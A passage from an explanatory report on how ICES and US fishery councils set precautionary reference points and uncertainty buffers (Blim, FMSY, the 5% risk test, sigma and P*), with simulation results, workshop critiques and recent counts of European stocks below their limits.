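The third step allows much more risk than the 5% ceiling on FMSY. Under the later wording in Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)*, the catch need only give the stock a 50% probability of being above Blim at the end of the forecast. A 2024 ICES guideline similarly calls for zero catch only where no fishing rate offers a better than even chance of recovery. A fleet may therefore keep fishing a depleted stock that has almost an even chance of still being below Blim a year later.

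This step also depends heavily on the forecast. In November 2024 ICES (2024) lowered its advice for cod on the Northern Shelf (the North Sea and nearby waters) from 19,321 to 15,511 tonnes. Scientists had found an error in the forecasting model, though the assessment had not changed. The corrected model predicted more natural deaths, so the fleet had to fish less for the weakest of the three substocks to rebuild. Where a forecast is very sensitive to its assumptions, for example about the number of young fish, the rule lets ICES advise zero catch. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES issues 2026 fishing advice for key European regions* reports zero-catch advice for haddock, cod, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea.

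Ministers do not have to use FMSY exactly. The European Union's plan for hake allows any rate from 0.147 to 0.37, a range chosen to reduce long-term yield by no more than 5%. This 5% is a loss of catch and is separate from the 5% risk. For 2026 the range corresponds to catches of 35,102 to 77,898 tonnes. ICES does not base its advice on the plan because Norway and the United Kingdom have not agreed to it.

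For many short-lived species, ICES instead advises catching whatever exceeds a fixed amount of spawners, much as it does for capelin. It often adds a cap on fishing mortality, which leaves more fish in the water when the stock is large and estimates of its size are less certain.

### How simulation finds the 5% rate

The FMSY on an ICES advice sheet is the lower of two numbers. One is the fishing mortality that gives the highest median catch in a long simulation. The other, FP.05, is the highest rate that leaves no more than a 5% probability of spawning biomass being below Blim in the long term. ICES calculates both for most stocks with a program called EQSIM, which works roughly as follows:

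1. Choose a fishing mortality and start a simulated stock.
2. Each year, draw growth, maturity and natural deaths at random from recent years of the assessment, and draw recruitment from a curve fitted to the stock's history, with random variation around it.
3. Let the fishing mortality miss the intended rate. The default error has a sigma of 0.212, and part of each year's error carries over into the next.
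4. Run the stock for 200 years, many times over, and keep the last 50 years of each run.
5. Count how often spawning biomass is below Blim, then repeat at other rates until the answer is 5%.

The old 5%, used to set Bpa, was the chance that a stock assessed at a certain size is already below Blim. The new 5% is the chance that a stock is below Blim after decades of fishing at a certain rate, so it accounts for random variation in recruitment as well as assessment errors. This is closer to how the whaling and dolphin rules were tuned.

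ICES originally calculated Fpa by lowering Flim with the sigma formula. The formula allowed for error in estimating fishing mortality, but it did not measure how often a stock fished at Fpa would end up below Blim. Fpa and the 5% test could therefore give different limits on safe fishing rates. By 2021 ICES had redefined Fpa as FP.05, so that one number serves as both the precautionary rate and the cap on FMSY.

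The new Fpa is calculated on the assumption that managers follow the advice rule and cut fishing as soon as biomass drops below the trigger. Albertsen and colleagues record doubts about this assumption because the old Fpa did not include it. They found that including the rule raised FMSY by 12% on average. For some stocks, the precautionary rate is now higher than Flim, the rate that is supposed to drive the stock down to its limit.

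The assumption can matter a lot, as it does for hake. Hake's Fpa was 0.25 in the advice for 2009 and 2010 and is now 0.54, though ICES has also replaced the assessment model since then. If boats fished at 0.54 in 2026, they would take 103,394 tonnes and leave 74,220 tonnes of spawning females, which is below the trigger. A rate of 0.54 passes the 5% test only because the simulated managers reduce fishing when the stock falls below the trigger.

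### A 5% test in European law

The European Union's 2016 plan for the Baltic Sea legally requires ministers to set catch limits so that the probability of spawning biomass falling below Blim is less than 5%. This test applies to each catch limit, whereas ICES's 5% test applies to a policy followed over decades, so a stock can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose that sigma is 0.2 and a stock is forecast to be 30% above Blim next year with no fishing. The chance that it would be below Blim is still 9%, so no catch limit can meet the Baltic clause's 5% limit, and on a literal reading the fishery has to close. ICES's advice rule would only lower the advised rate to 94% of FMSY, because the trigger would be 39% above Blim. The Baltic clause in effect closes the fishery below Bpa, the level at which ICES starts to reduce the advised rate gradually.

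In 2025 this difference contributed to a dispute over Baltic catch limits, including those for herring. FishSec (2025), in joint recommendations from environmental groups for the 2026 limits, criticised the Council of Ministers for its reluctance to follow the rules on spawning stocks, and asked ministers to put the ecosystem ahead of short-term economic interests. The clause gives ministers no intermediate option when a stock is somewhat above Blim and the estimate is poor.

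The European Commission proposed an alternative to a zero limit for stocks in a worse state. Its proposal for the 2025 limits, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2024)386* (2024), kept a targeted fishery closed but allowed a small catch by boats fishing for other species. The Commission cited the economic and social consequences of a zero limit.

### What a narrow estimate does to the buffer

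In 1998 ICES had set most of its sigmas by judgement. For hake it now takes sigma from the assessment, which gives 0.147. The precautionary point is therefore

Bpa = 61,563 × exp(1.645 × 0.147) = 78,405 tonnes.

Since ICES also uses Bpa as the trigger, an assessment with low estimated uncertainty both narrows the margin and delays the response to a decline. With the older default of 0.2, the trigger would be 85,500 tonnes. With the 0.36 that Ralston and colleagues measured between successive American assessments, it would be 111,300 tonnes, just above the 2026 forecast for hake.

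If 0.36 is closer to the real error for hake, a stock assessed at Bpa has a 25% chance of being below Blim, rather than 5%. Nobody has shown that it is, but the 0.147 was estimated within a single model, and the hake assessment has also been biased. ICES notes that each new year of data has tended to lower earlier estimates of spawning biomass, although the 2025 data raised them. If the assessment is 27% too high, a stock assessed at Bpa is actually at Blim.

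So measuring sigma has not clearly improved on setting it by judgment. The measured value is reproducible and differs between stocks, as it should, but it is smaller than the judged values that ICES's scientists had found to be two to three times too low.

### Stocks without a full assessment

Most of the stocks that ICES advises on have no usable Blim or FMSY. Around 60% of more than 260 stocks are data-limited, according to Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*. ICES sorts stocks into six categories. The first two have full assessments or simpler population models, the third has a survey or similar index of abundance, and the fifth and sixth have little more than catch records. (The fourth consists mostly of Norway lobster, for which scientists can infer abundance from similar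 grounds.)

From 2012 ICES used a simple rule for stocks with an index. It compared the average of the last two years' index with the average of the three years before, and changed the previous advice in proportion, by no more than 20% either way. ICES then cut the result by 20%, the precautionary buffer, unless there was evidence that the stock was in good condition.

Suppose the last advice was 1,000 tonnes and the index has dropped by a quarter. The cap limits the reduction to 20%, which gives 800 tonnes, and the buffer lowers that to 640. This rule can cut the advice by at most 36% in one step, however badly the stock is doing.

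ICES always applied the buffer if fishing pressure was too high or the stock too small, and left it out if both were satisfactory. If one or both were unknown, it applied the buffer unless the trends were reassuring. When only stock size was unknown, a rise of more than half in the index could be enough to leave the buffer out. If fishing pressure was also unknown, fishing effort had to be stable or falling as well. For stocks with only catch records, ICES took 20% off the recent average catch or advice.

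Under the buffer, the fleet faced a cut unless scientists could show that the stock was safe. But the buffer was the same size whether the survey was precise or noisy, a weakness it shared with the American default of 75% of FMSY. ICES had nevertheless tested the framework by simulation in 2017 and found it generally appropriate.

In 2021 ICES began replacing its rule for stocks that have an index. Scientists first try to fit a surplus production model, a statistical model related to the parabola in the first section. If the fit works, they forecast the catch as a probability distribution and advise its 35th percentile. The cut from the median grows with the uncertainty, as under P*. With a log-normal error, the 35th percentile is 13% below the median when sigma is 0.36 and 24% below when sigma is 0.72.

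If the model does not fit, ICES can use what it calls the rfb rule:

next advice = last advice × r × f × b × m.

The factor r is the trend in the index. The factor f compares the length of the fish in the catch with a target length, because heavy fishing leaves few old, large fish. The biomass safeguard, b, reduces the advice when the index is low. Scientists used simulations to tune the last factor, m. For example, if r were 0.95, f 0.9, b 1 and m 0.95, advice of 1,000 tonnes would become 812 tonnes.

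The multiplier has replaced the 20% buffer. Like the 41st percentile in the whaling procedure, it is a setting that worked in simulations, so its value alone can't be read as a probability. A stability clause limits each change in the advice to a 30% fall or a 20% rise. After a 30% fall, the advice needs two 20% rises to return to its starting level.

Progress has been slower for stocks without an index. At a workshop in September 2025, Amaro and colleagues refined two methods that use catches and fish lengths to advise on stocks in the last three categories. They also confirmed an earlier recommendation to use stricter rules for slow-growing species, such as deep-sea species.

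### The 2021 test on 68 stocks

In November 2021 a workshop chaired by Massimiliano Cardinale and Henning Winker reviewed the whole system for stocks with full assessments. In the workshop's report, Albertsen and colleagues describe a simulation of 68 stocks that tested how well ICES's rule would work if its assumptions about recruitment were wrong.

They simulated each stock, with recruitment declining gradually as spawners become scarce. They based the steepness of the decline on the stock's own data and what biologists know about related species. They then simulated 60 years of fishing under ICES's official FMSY and trigger, 250 times for each stock, and examined the last ten years of each run. They repeated this with four other ways of choosing the fishing rate and the trigger, and with a version that used the true values.

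ICES's rule did worst, with the lowest long-term catches, the highest risk of falling below the limits, and the lowest chance of keeping stocks at BMSY. Its FMSY was typically about 30% above the true value. The best results came from choosing the fishing rate that should hold a stock at 40% of its unfished biomass. That method set the rate about 40% too low but still produced larger catches than ICES's rule.

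ICES's FMSY was too high largely because it came from simulations that used the two-line recruitment curve described earlier. In those simulations, heavy fishing does not reduce recruitment until the stock has fallen almost to Blim.

The 5% cap should correct this, but it has little effect if Blim is very low. Blim was below 10% of unfished biomass for about half the stocks, and ranged from 1.3% to 38%. The median trigger was only 14% of unfished biomass, or 60% of BMSY, while Canada begins its cuts at 80% of BMSY. For cod, recent estimates put the onset of the Allee effect between 10% and 25% of unfished biomass, so some stocks could be in that range before ICES's rule began any cuts.

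Differences between groups of fish support this explanation. The cap lowered FMSY for 11 of the 12 stocks of herring, sardine and sprat, and ICES's rule mostly kept those stocks from being overfished in the simulation. The cap lowered FMSY for only 30% of the stocks of cod and its relatives and 25% of the flatfish stocks, and most stocks in these two groups ended up overfished.

The test put ICES's rule at a disadvantage because the artificial stocks followed a different recruitment curve from the one ICES usually assumed, while two of the rival methods assumed the right kind of curve. But two other rivals also did better than ICES's rule, one using a two-line curve with a floor under Blim and the other assuming no curve at all. The test also gave every method a perfect assessment of the stock, which made the test easier for all of them.

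The workshop proposed to:

- estimate Blim from recruitment data only where the bend is clear, and otherwise set it at 10 to 25% of unfished biomass
- replace direct estimates of FMSY with more cautious substitutes, such as the rate that holds a stock at 40% of unfished biomass
- calculate the 5% rate without assuming that managers follow the advice rule
- publish a biomass target, and tie the trigger to it or to a larger multiple of Blim
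- abolish Bpa and Fpa.

One option was to put the trigger at twice Blim. For hake that would be 123,126 tonnes, above the 2026 forecast. The advised rate would fall from 0.24 to about 0.215 and the catch to about 49,000 tonnes, 10% less than ICES advised.

### The argument since 2021

The organisers left it to a second workshop, in early 2022, to decide what to substitute for FMSY, where to set the trigger and which probabilities to accept. That workshop did not settle these questions, and ICES later set up a third to try the ideas on real stocks.

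The main objection is that the proposals replace one doubtful number with another. Few scientists have ever seen an unfished stock, so unfished biomass comes from a model. Albertsen and colleagues admitted that both the estimate and the right fraction of it to use are hard to determine. In May 2022 ICES defended its refusal to use even BMSY, arguing that past trends may provide little information about it and that estimates are very sensitive to the assumption that the sea will not change. This is a fair objection to a precise biomass target but a weaker one to a floor under Blim, because the lowest biomass on record depends on past fishing and can be far too low as a limit.

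ICES's 2024 *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point* calculated reference points for more than 20 stocks. It kept the existing ways of finding Blim but recommended checking each result against unfished biomass, and using a percentage of unfished biomass if the result looked unreasonable. It also recommended setting Blim above the Allee threshold wherever scientists can estimate one, and replacing the lowest observed biomass as a basis for Blim.

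It disagreed with the 2021 proposals on two points. It wanted the calculation of Fpa to keep assuming that managers follow the advice rule, and it found that results were not very sensitive to the trigger. It saw benefits in fishing below FMSY and reported that the main drawback was the immediate loss of catch, but it could not define a lower target that would mean the same thing for every stock.

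The 2024 workshop also recommended that simulations include the delay between data and management. An assessment made in 2025 uses data up to 2024 to set the catch for 2026, so a stock can shrink for two years before the catch responds. EQSIM omits this delay. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, measured its effect on four stocks off western Europe. Their simulation includes the delay, gives the advice rule an imperfect estimate of the stock, and keeps details that EQSIM has to drop, such as separate sexes.

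| Stock | FMSY from EQSIM | FMSY from the fuller simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | −10% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | −31% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | −15% |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | −10% |

Fishing at EQSIM's FMSY broke the 5% limit for every stock except the seabream, although EQSIM is supposed to enforce that limit. Pollack is the most informative case because both simulations used the same simple model of the stock, so the missing delay and feedback probably explain most of the gap. Four stocks are a small sample, but ICES got similar results in 2019, when it ran full simulations of management for five North Sea stocks. For whiting, the highest fishing rate that met the 5% limit was 0.10 to 0.11, compared with an official FMSY of 0.172. For autumn-spawning herring, it was 0.22, compared with 0.26.

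Winker and colleagues also calculated that fishing at about 60% of EQSIM's FMSY would reduce the long-term catch by around 5% and leave between 20% and 80% more spawning fish. They want ICES to treat FMSY as an upper limit instead of a target, an approach set out in the Fish Stocks Agreement thirty years earlier.

ICES has so far changed its methods more than its rule. The general text in force is ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024), last revised in June 2025. The *Technical guidelines* include separate documents on reference points for stocks with full assessments and on rules for data-limited stocks. The hake advice of June 2025 still has a Bpa, an Fpa and a trigger equal to Bpa, all of which the 2021 workshop had wanted to abolish or move. But in 2025, when scientists revised the reference points for the four stocks in Winker and colleagues' study, they followed the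 2024 recommendations and set Blim at 10% of unfished biomass for white anglerfish and 15% for blackspot seabream.

Setting the fishing rate below FMSY for healthy stocks remains under discussion. In February 2026, Gaichas, a vice-chair of ICES's advisory committee, showed the committee how the American councils do this (*US Reference Points and Buffers*). The councils' methods differ, she explained, but all put a buffer on the fishing rate.

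## The United States re-estimates its uncertainty (2012 to 2026)

The American buffers that ICES's advisers were studying in 2026 differ from those of 2011. The Pacific council now uses a larger sigma, which grows as an assessment ages. The Mid-Atlantic council, which manages fisheries from New York to North Carolina, has changed how much risk it accepts at each stock size. In Alaska, scientists score concerns that their models omit and can enlarge a buffer in response.

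### Measuring the error in the overfishing limit

Ralston and colleagues had derived the old sigma of 0.36 from differences between assessments' estimates of past spawning biomass, but the buffer is meant to cover error in a future overfishing limit (OFL). According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), the council's scientific committee had warned in 2010 that the sigma estimate might rise.

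In *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), a draft for the council, Privitera-Johnson and Punt first repeated the old method with newer assessments. They then projected each assessment of seven groundfish stocks forward 25 years from 1998, 2003 and 2008, assuming fishing at the council's proxy for FMSY, and compared the different assessments' predictions for each stock in each year. The figures changed slightly in their final paper, *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management* (2019).

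| Quantity compared | Sigma in the draft | Sigma in the final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Past spawning biomass, 17 stocks | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| Projected spawning biomass, 7 stocks | 0.422 | 0.413 |
| Projected OFL, 7 stocks | 0.533 | 0.502 |

The choice of stocks does not explain the rise. When Privitera-Johnson and Punt applied the old method to the 18 assessments they had projected, sigma was only 0.286.

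The OFL is more uncertain than biomass because it is biomass multiplied by a fishing rate, and estimates of both vary between assessments. If two assessments put the invented stock at 200,000 tonnes but estimate FMSY at 0.20 and 0.25, their OFLs are 40,000 and 50,000 tonnes. For bocaccio, a rockfish, sigma is 0.12 for projected biomass and 0.39 for the projected OFL.

Disagreements about biomass and FMSY can also cancel. An assessment with a biomass of 250,000 tonnes and an FMSY of 0.16 also gives an OFL of 40,000 tonnes. For Pacific ocean perch, sigma was 0.85 for biomass but only 0.38 for the OFL. But across the seven stocks, the disagreements added up more often than they cancelled.

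### How the council arrived at 0.5

A council sets catch limits for the next few years, so its scientists preferred one-year projections, repeated from 15 starting years. These gave a sigma of 0.562 with average recruitment and 0.439 with random recruitment. Estimates of past biomass had differed less for the seven stocks than for the full 17 (0.342 against 0.389), so the scientists scaled the random-recruitment figure up in proportion: 0.439 × 0.389 / 0.342 = 0.50.

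Random recruitment lowered sigma, which is odd because it adds a source of variation. The published formulas suggest that the cause is a divisor. Most stocks have only two to four assessments, and the usual correction for such a small sample is to divide the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of assessments. The calculation with average recruitment does this, but the one with random recruitment makes 100 simulated copies of each assessment and counts every copy as an observation, so the correction almost vanishes. For 18 assessments of seven stocks, changing the divisor alone turns 0.562 into 0.439. If the council had scaled up 0.562 instead, its sigma would have been 0.64.

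### A buffer that grows with age

The old sigma stayed the same regardless of the assessment's age. Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, measured how fast an error grows. For each of 21 assessment models, they built a pessimistic version with about a third less spawning biomass, then projected both versions for ten years with the same catches. The same catch takes a bigger share of the smaller stock, so the gap between them usually widens. By the tenth year, the median gap corresponded to a sigma of 0.60, up from 0.36.

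The council's schedule adds 7.5% of the starting sigma each year, which raises sigma by 67% in nine years. The table, based on a presentation by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019), shows the effect at a P* of 0.45.

| Data on the stock | Old sigma | New sigma, year 1 | New sigma, year 10 | Old buffer | New buffer, year 1 | New buffer, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
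| Moderate | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 8.7% | 11.8% | 19.0% |
| Poor | 1.44 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For the invented stock with an OFL of 40,000 tonnes, the acceptable biological catch (ABC) drops from 38,200 tonnes to 37,600, and to 36,000 if nobody reassesses the stock for ten years. The new sigma is 39% larger than the old one but lowers the ABC by less than 2%. At a P* of 0.25, the same change would have widened the buffer from 22% to 29%. The sigma of 0.64 would give a buffer of only 7.7% at the council's P*.

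The schedule is a much milder version of the penalty that the La Jolla workshop proposed for old dolphin surveys.

A single rate of ageing also fits some species badly. Wetzel and Hamel found that sigma more than tripled in ten years for bocaccio and Dover sole, while for yelloweye rockfish it barely changed. Among rockfish, the error grew faster in species with higher natural mortality, because unmeasured recruits replace the measured fish sooner. For Pacific sardine, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Table of Scientific Uncertainty Buffers for Pacific Sardine* (2023) makes the yearly increase proportional to natural mortality, M:

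yearly increase in sigma = 0.52 × M × starting sigma.

With M at 0.59, sigma grows by 31% of its starting value each year. After three years, a starting sigma of 0.5 rises to 0.97 for sardine, compared with 0.61 under the standard schedule.

### The Mid-Atlantic ties accepted risk to stock size

The Pacific council usually keeps P* constant and protects depleted stocks with a separate rule, while the Mid-Atlantic council builds that protection into P*. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Omnibus Acceptable Biological Catch and Risk Policy Framework Adjustment* (2019) reviews the policy the council adopted in 2011, which based the accepted probability of overfishing on the ratio of biomass to BMSY. The probability was 40% for a stock at or above BMSY and fell in a straight line to zero at a tenth of BMSY. For "atypical" species, whose life history made them more vulnerable, the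 maximum was 35%.

The revision that the council approved in December 2019 raised the line and extended it. With x as biomass divided by BMSY, the rule is now:

- P* = 0 when x is at or below 0.1
- P* = 0.45 × (x − 0.1) / 0.9 when x is between 0.1 and 1
- P* = 0.45 + 0.08 × (x − 1) when x is between 1 and 1.5
- P* = 0.49 when x is above 1.5.

NOAA Fisheries' *Adjustments to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's Risk Policy* (2020) explains that the change allows higher catch limits for healthy stocks. The change also dropped the "atypical" category. The next table gives the result for a sigma of 0.5.

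| Biomass / BMSY | P* before | P* since 2020 | ABC / OFL before | ABC / OFL since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 47% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 63% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 88% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 88% | 99% |

When a stock declines, its ABC falls both because the OFL shrinks with the biomass and because the ABC becomes a smaller share of the OFL. If the invented stock falls from BMSY to half of BMSY, its OFL drops from 40,000 to 20,000 tonnes and its ABC from 37,600 to 13,100 tonnes.

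The rule depends on sigma, however. If scientists use a sigma of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the buffer for a stock at half of BMSY shrinks from 34% of its OFL to 16%. The rule also works only if the biomass estimate is roughly right. If scientists estimate twice the true biomass, a stock at half of BMSY appears to be at BMSY and gets the full P* of 0.45.

The council began reviewing its policy in 2016 and postponed a decision until it had more analysis of the economic effects. Muffley (2019), in *Risk Policy Framework Meeting #2*, lists the reports the council then received, one by John Wiedenmann on fine-tuning the rule and another by Cyrus Teng and Doug Lipton on the economics of alternative rules for summer flounder, with implications for scup and butterfish. The council also used a management strategy evaluation, which tests a rule on simulated stocks. It concluded from this evaluation that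 it could take a little more risk and gain economically, for example with summer flounder. The result supports a small increase in risk for healthy stocks, but the revised line also accepts slightly more risk for depleted ones.

### Scoring what the model leaves out

Neither sigma nor P* changes when a heatwave hits the stock after the last survey. In Alaska, scientists had long been able to recommend an ABC below the maximum that the control rule allowed, but they had no common criteria for doing so. *A risk table to address concerns external to stock assessments* (Dorn and Zador, 2020) cites a review that found 76 such cuts between 2003 and 2017. The cuts ranged from under 10% to over 90%, and the most common was 15%.

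Dorn and Zador's risk table scores three kinds of concern from 1 (normal) to 4 (extreme): problems with the assessment, unusual changes in the population, and adverse conditions in the ecosystem. The highest of the three becomes the overall score. Scientists tried the table on six stocks in 2018.

| Stock | Maximum ABC | Final ABC | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Alaska cod | 19,670 t | 17,000 t | 13.6% |
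| Gulf of Alaska pollock | 158,520 t | 135,850 t | 14.3% |
| Sablefish | 28,170 t | 15,070 t | 47% |
| Eastern Bering Sea pollock | 3,096,000 t | 2,163,000 t | 30% |
| Eastern Bering Sea cod | 181,000 t | 181,000 t | none |
| Atka mackerel | 68,500 t | 68,500 t | none |

The sablefish cut shows how a table can account for concerns that a formula leaves out. The assessment estimated that the 2014 year class was more than seven times the average, the largest ever, while older fish were becoming scarcer. Taking such an estimate at face value leads to a large recommended catch of fish that may not exist, or may mature later than usual. The scientists scored this as an extreme concern and cut the ABC by nearly half. With a sigma of 0.5, a council would need a P* of about 0.11 to get the same cut.

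For Bering Sea cod, however, the council's scientific committee rejected a 20% cut to the catch. A review team had scored the stock at 2 to 3 and proposed the cut, but the committee refused because the assessment already included the poor recruitment that worried the team. Counting it again would have made the catch too low.

Dorn and Zador had suggested a fixed percentage cut for each score, but the scientific committee declined, so similar scores can lead to different cuts. The table can only be used to lower the ABC. Industry representatives worried that it would lead to more cuts, but Dorn and Zador did not see this happen.

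On the west coast, the CCIEA Team (2024), which studies the ecosystem of the California Current, proposed using the table to choose sigma. It advised against linking the table to P* because the Pacific council usually sets P* at 0.45, the maximum its plan allows, and good conditions could not raise it further. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Groundfish Management* (2025) describes a trial on three rockfish assessments, for demonstration only. Yellowtail would have kept the default sigma of 0.5. Chilipepper scored "favorable", which would have lowered its sigma to 0.25, and quillback off California scored "unfavorable", which would have raised its sigma to 0.75. The committee gave quillback a sigma of 0.75 anyway, for other reasons.

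The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Ecosystem Workgroup Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025) credits the tables with improving discussion between ecosystem and assessment scientists. The tables would have much less effect on the catch. At a P* of 0.45, sigmas of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give buffers of 3%, 6% and 9%, so even the worst score would cut the catch less than a typical Alaskan reduction. Lowering sigma to 0.25 is hard to justify, since Ralston and colleagues had called 0.36 a lower bound. The chilipepper assessment also had a strong retrospective bias.

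### The same P* for fast and slow species

Simulations can estimate how far a stock will fall, which P* does not measure. In *Evaluating the impact of buffers to account for scientific uncertainty*, Punt, Siddeek and colleagues (2012) simulated how buffers for red king crab in Bristol Bay, Alaska, would affect catch, revenue, and the chances of overfishing and of the stock becoming overfished. With these results, a council can choose a buffer based on its effects on the stock and the fishery, rather than on a probability alone.

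Simulations can also test P* when the assessment behind it is overconfident. *Accounting for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Using Management Strategy Evaluation*, a 2014 conference paper, gives the example of natural mortality, which analysts often treat as fixed because they rarely have data on how it varies.

Even with a correct sigma, the same P* carries different biological risks for short-lived and long-lived species. Suppose an assessment estimates twice as many fish as there are, so the fleet fishes at double FMSY for five years, starting from BMSY. Under the parabola, three stocks that differ only in their growth rate, r, end up at very different biomasses.

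| Growth rate, r | Biomass after five years, as a share of BMSY | Years of closure needed to return to BMSY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (long-lived) | 80% | 4.1 |
| 0.4 (the invented stock) | 50% | 2.7 |
| 1.0 (short-lived) | 29% | 1.8 |

All three fleets exceed their limit by the same proportion, so P* treats them alike. But if Blim is 20% of unfished biomass (40% of BMSY), only the short-lived stock has fallen below it. The long-lived stock is in more danger from an uncorrected error. After 20 years at double FMSY, it would be at half of BMSY and would need 11 years of closure to recover.

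Frequent assessments therefore protect short-lived species better than a slightly lower P* does. Scientists on the west coast assess sardine and mackerel about once a year. For long-lived species, the priority is to find errors that successive assessments share.

### Too much caution or too little

The fishing industry objects mostly to sudden cuts. In November 2025 the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) adopted a statement that attributed steep changes in catch limits to new assessments and to "staleness penalties", the yearly growth in sigma. Boats catch many groundfish species together, so a low limit for one can stop them from catching others that are plentiful. A 6% buffer on a scarce species can therefore cost a fleet much more than 6% of its income.

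The ageing schedule also penalises fishers for a delay they do not control, since government scientists decide when to assess a stock. In 2025 the scientific committee applied a faster schedule to species with natural mortality above 0.15. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), industry advisers called this a "behind-the-scenes change" and refused to endorse new projections for bocaccio and Oregon black rockfish. Biology supports the committee's change, but the advisers' complaint about procedure was fair, because they could not find the revised formula clearly set out in the council's guidelines. The council adopted projections for both stocks that November.

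The opposite argument is that the buffers cover only a small part of the error. Privitera-Johnson and Punt consider even their own figures too low, because their projections hold growth, natural mortality and the shape of the recruitment curve constant. For canary rockfish, the one-year projections gave a sigma of 1.19, meaning that its two assessments produced OFLs that differed by a factor of about five. Two assessments of one stock are weak evidence, but a 6% buffer gives almost no protection against an error that large. It also would not have helped in New England, where groundfish assessments were repeatedly too high.

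The critics who want more caution have the better evidence on the size of the errors. But a larger sigma would increase the buffer only slightly while P* stays at 0.45. With a sigma of 0.5, lowering P* to 0.40 would double the buffer to 12%, a bigger change than the re-estimate of sigma produced.

The industry has a stronger case against the speed of cuts than against the size of the buffer, which barely reduces long-term yield. Most abrupt changes in catch limits come from new assessments. The council is analysing 2027 catch limits for widow rockfish of between 4,796 and 9,754 tonnes while its scientists review a disputed assessment.

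### Council policy and federal rules in 2026

Since 2016, federal guidelines have let councils phase in a change to the ABC over up to three years and carry unused catch forward. The Pacific council's November 2025 proposals would add both options to its groundfish plan. One version would let the ABC rise as high as the OFL after a year in which boats did not catch their full quota. This would remove the buffer for scientific uncertainty in the year of the increase and raise the accepted risk of overfishing to 50%. Such an increase is easier to defend for long-lived fish than for short-lived ones, because most long-lived fish survive to the next season.

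The council's default P* is still 0.45 for most of the stocks whose 2027 and 2028 limits it is reconsidering, and 0.40 for yelloweye rockfish. One alternative for canary rockfish would drop the rule that cuts catches when biomass falls below 40% of its unfished level. That rule protects the stock from errors that the 6% buffer cannot cover. An alternative for chilipepper would fix the catch at 2,114 tonnes, the stock's estimated long-term yield. This is safe at first because the stock is at 83% of its unfished size, but the catch limit would not fall if the stock declined.

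By November 2025, the New England council's staff were compiling risk matrices for groundfish that covered the state of the fishery and its ports as well as the stocks. The CCIEA Team had urged caution about adding such factors to the west coast tables, because a town's dependence on fishing can be a reason for more caution or less.

The federal requirement to allow for scientific uncertainty was still in place in March 2026, when a proposed rule for mackerel, squid and butterfish in the Federal Register (2026) described the ABC as a catch that accounts for uncertainty in the OFL. The political pressure is towards larger catches. In September, NOAA Fisheries set out priorities under a presidential order in *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (2026) and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to fishing. Sturgeon (2026), in *NOAA Fisheries Takes A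 'Sharp Turn Away From Science'*, reported that the agency's focus on commercial interests threatens fisheries science. Fewer surveys and assessments could instead lead to smaller catches on the west coast, because estimates would be older and the council's schedule reduces catches as estimates age.

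## Whether stocks stayed above their limits

Most assessed stocks in European and American waters are above their biomass limits, but in the European seas where stocks below Blim can be counted, their share is well over the 5% that ICES's rules are meant to allow. Fishing pressure has fallen a lot since the early 2000s, but biomass has recovered less, and several stocks off Ireland and south-west England have become so small that ICES advises catching none.

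### European stocks against Blim and Bpa

If fleets had fished every stock for decades at a rate that passes ICES's 5% test, no more than about one stock in twenty should be below Blim at any given time.

ICES's *Working Group on the Assessment of Demersal Stocks in the North Sea* (2025) reports the state of eight stocks of bottom-living fish in the North Sea and neighbouring waters.

| Spawning biomass | Stocks |
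|---|---|
| Above MSY Btrigger | Haddock, whiting, witch, turbot, North Sea plaice |
| Just above Blim | Saithe |
| Below Blim | Eastern Channel sole, eastern Channel plaice |

Two stocks in eight is 25%, but with so few stocks this could be bad luck. If each had an independent 5% chance of being below Blim, two or more of the eight would be below it about 6% of the time. The two stocks also share the same waters, and probably the same bad years, which makes it more likely that both would be below Blim by chance. However, the count leaves out cod, because ICES postponed its advice to the autumn. In September 2025 ICES advised a zero catch of Northern Shelf cod for 2026. CMS reports that the southern substock was so depleted that any catch would have pushed it below its limit.

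Stocks are in a worse state in the Celtic Seas, an ICES region that includes the Celtic Sea, the Irish Sea and the waters west of Scotland. ICES (2025) announced in June that the number of stocks there below Blim had been increasing. It advised zero catch in 2026 for cod, haddock, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea. This was the first such advice for haddock, and it followed three years in which almost no young fish joined the stock.

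Under the advice rule, zero-catch advice normally means that the stock would still be below Blim after a year without fishing. ICES considers this highly likely for haddock if recruitment stays as low as it was from 2022 to 2024. The region has 27 stocks with full assessments, according to the *78th plenary report* of the European Union's scientific committee for fisheries (Nord and Doerner, 2025). The four zero-catch stocks are 15% of these, three times the intended share, and the true share may be higher because some of the 27 may have no Blim. In mid-2026 ICES again advised zero catch for all four. According to the campaign group Blue Marine Foundation, it also advised zero catch for Irish Sea plaice for the first time, having already done so for Irish Sea cod and whiting.

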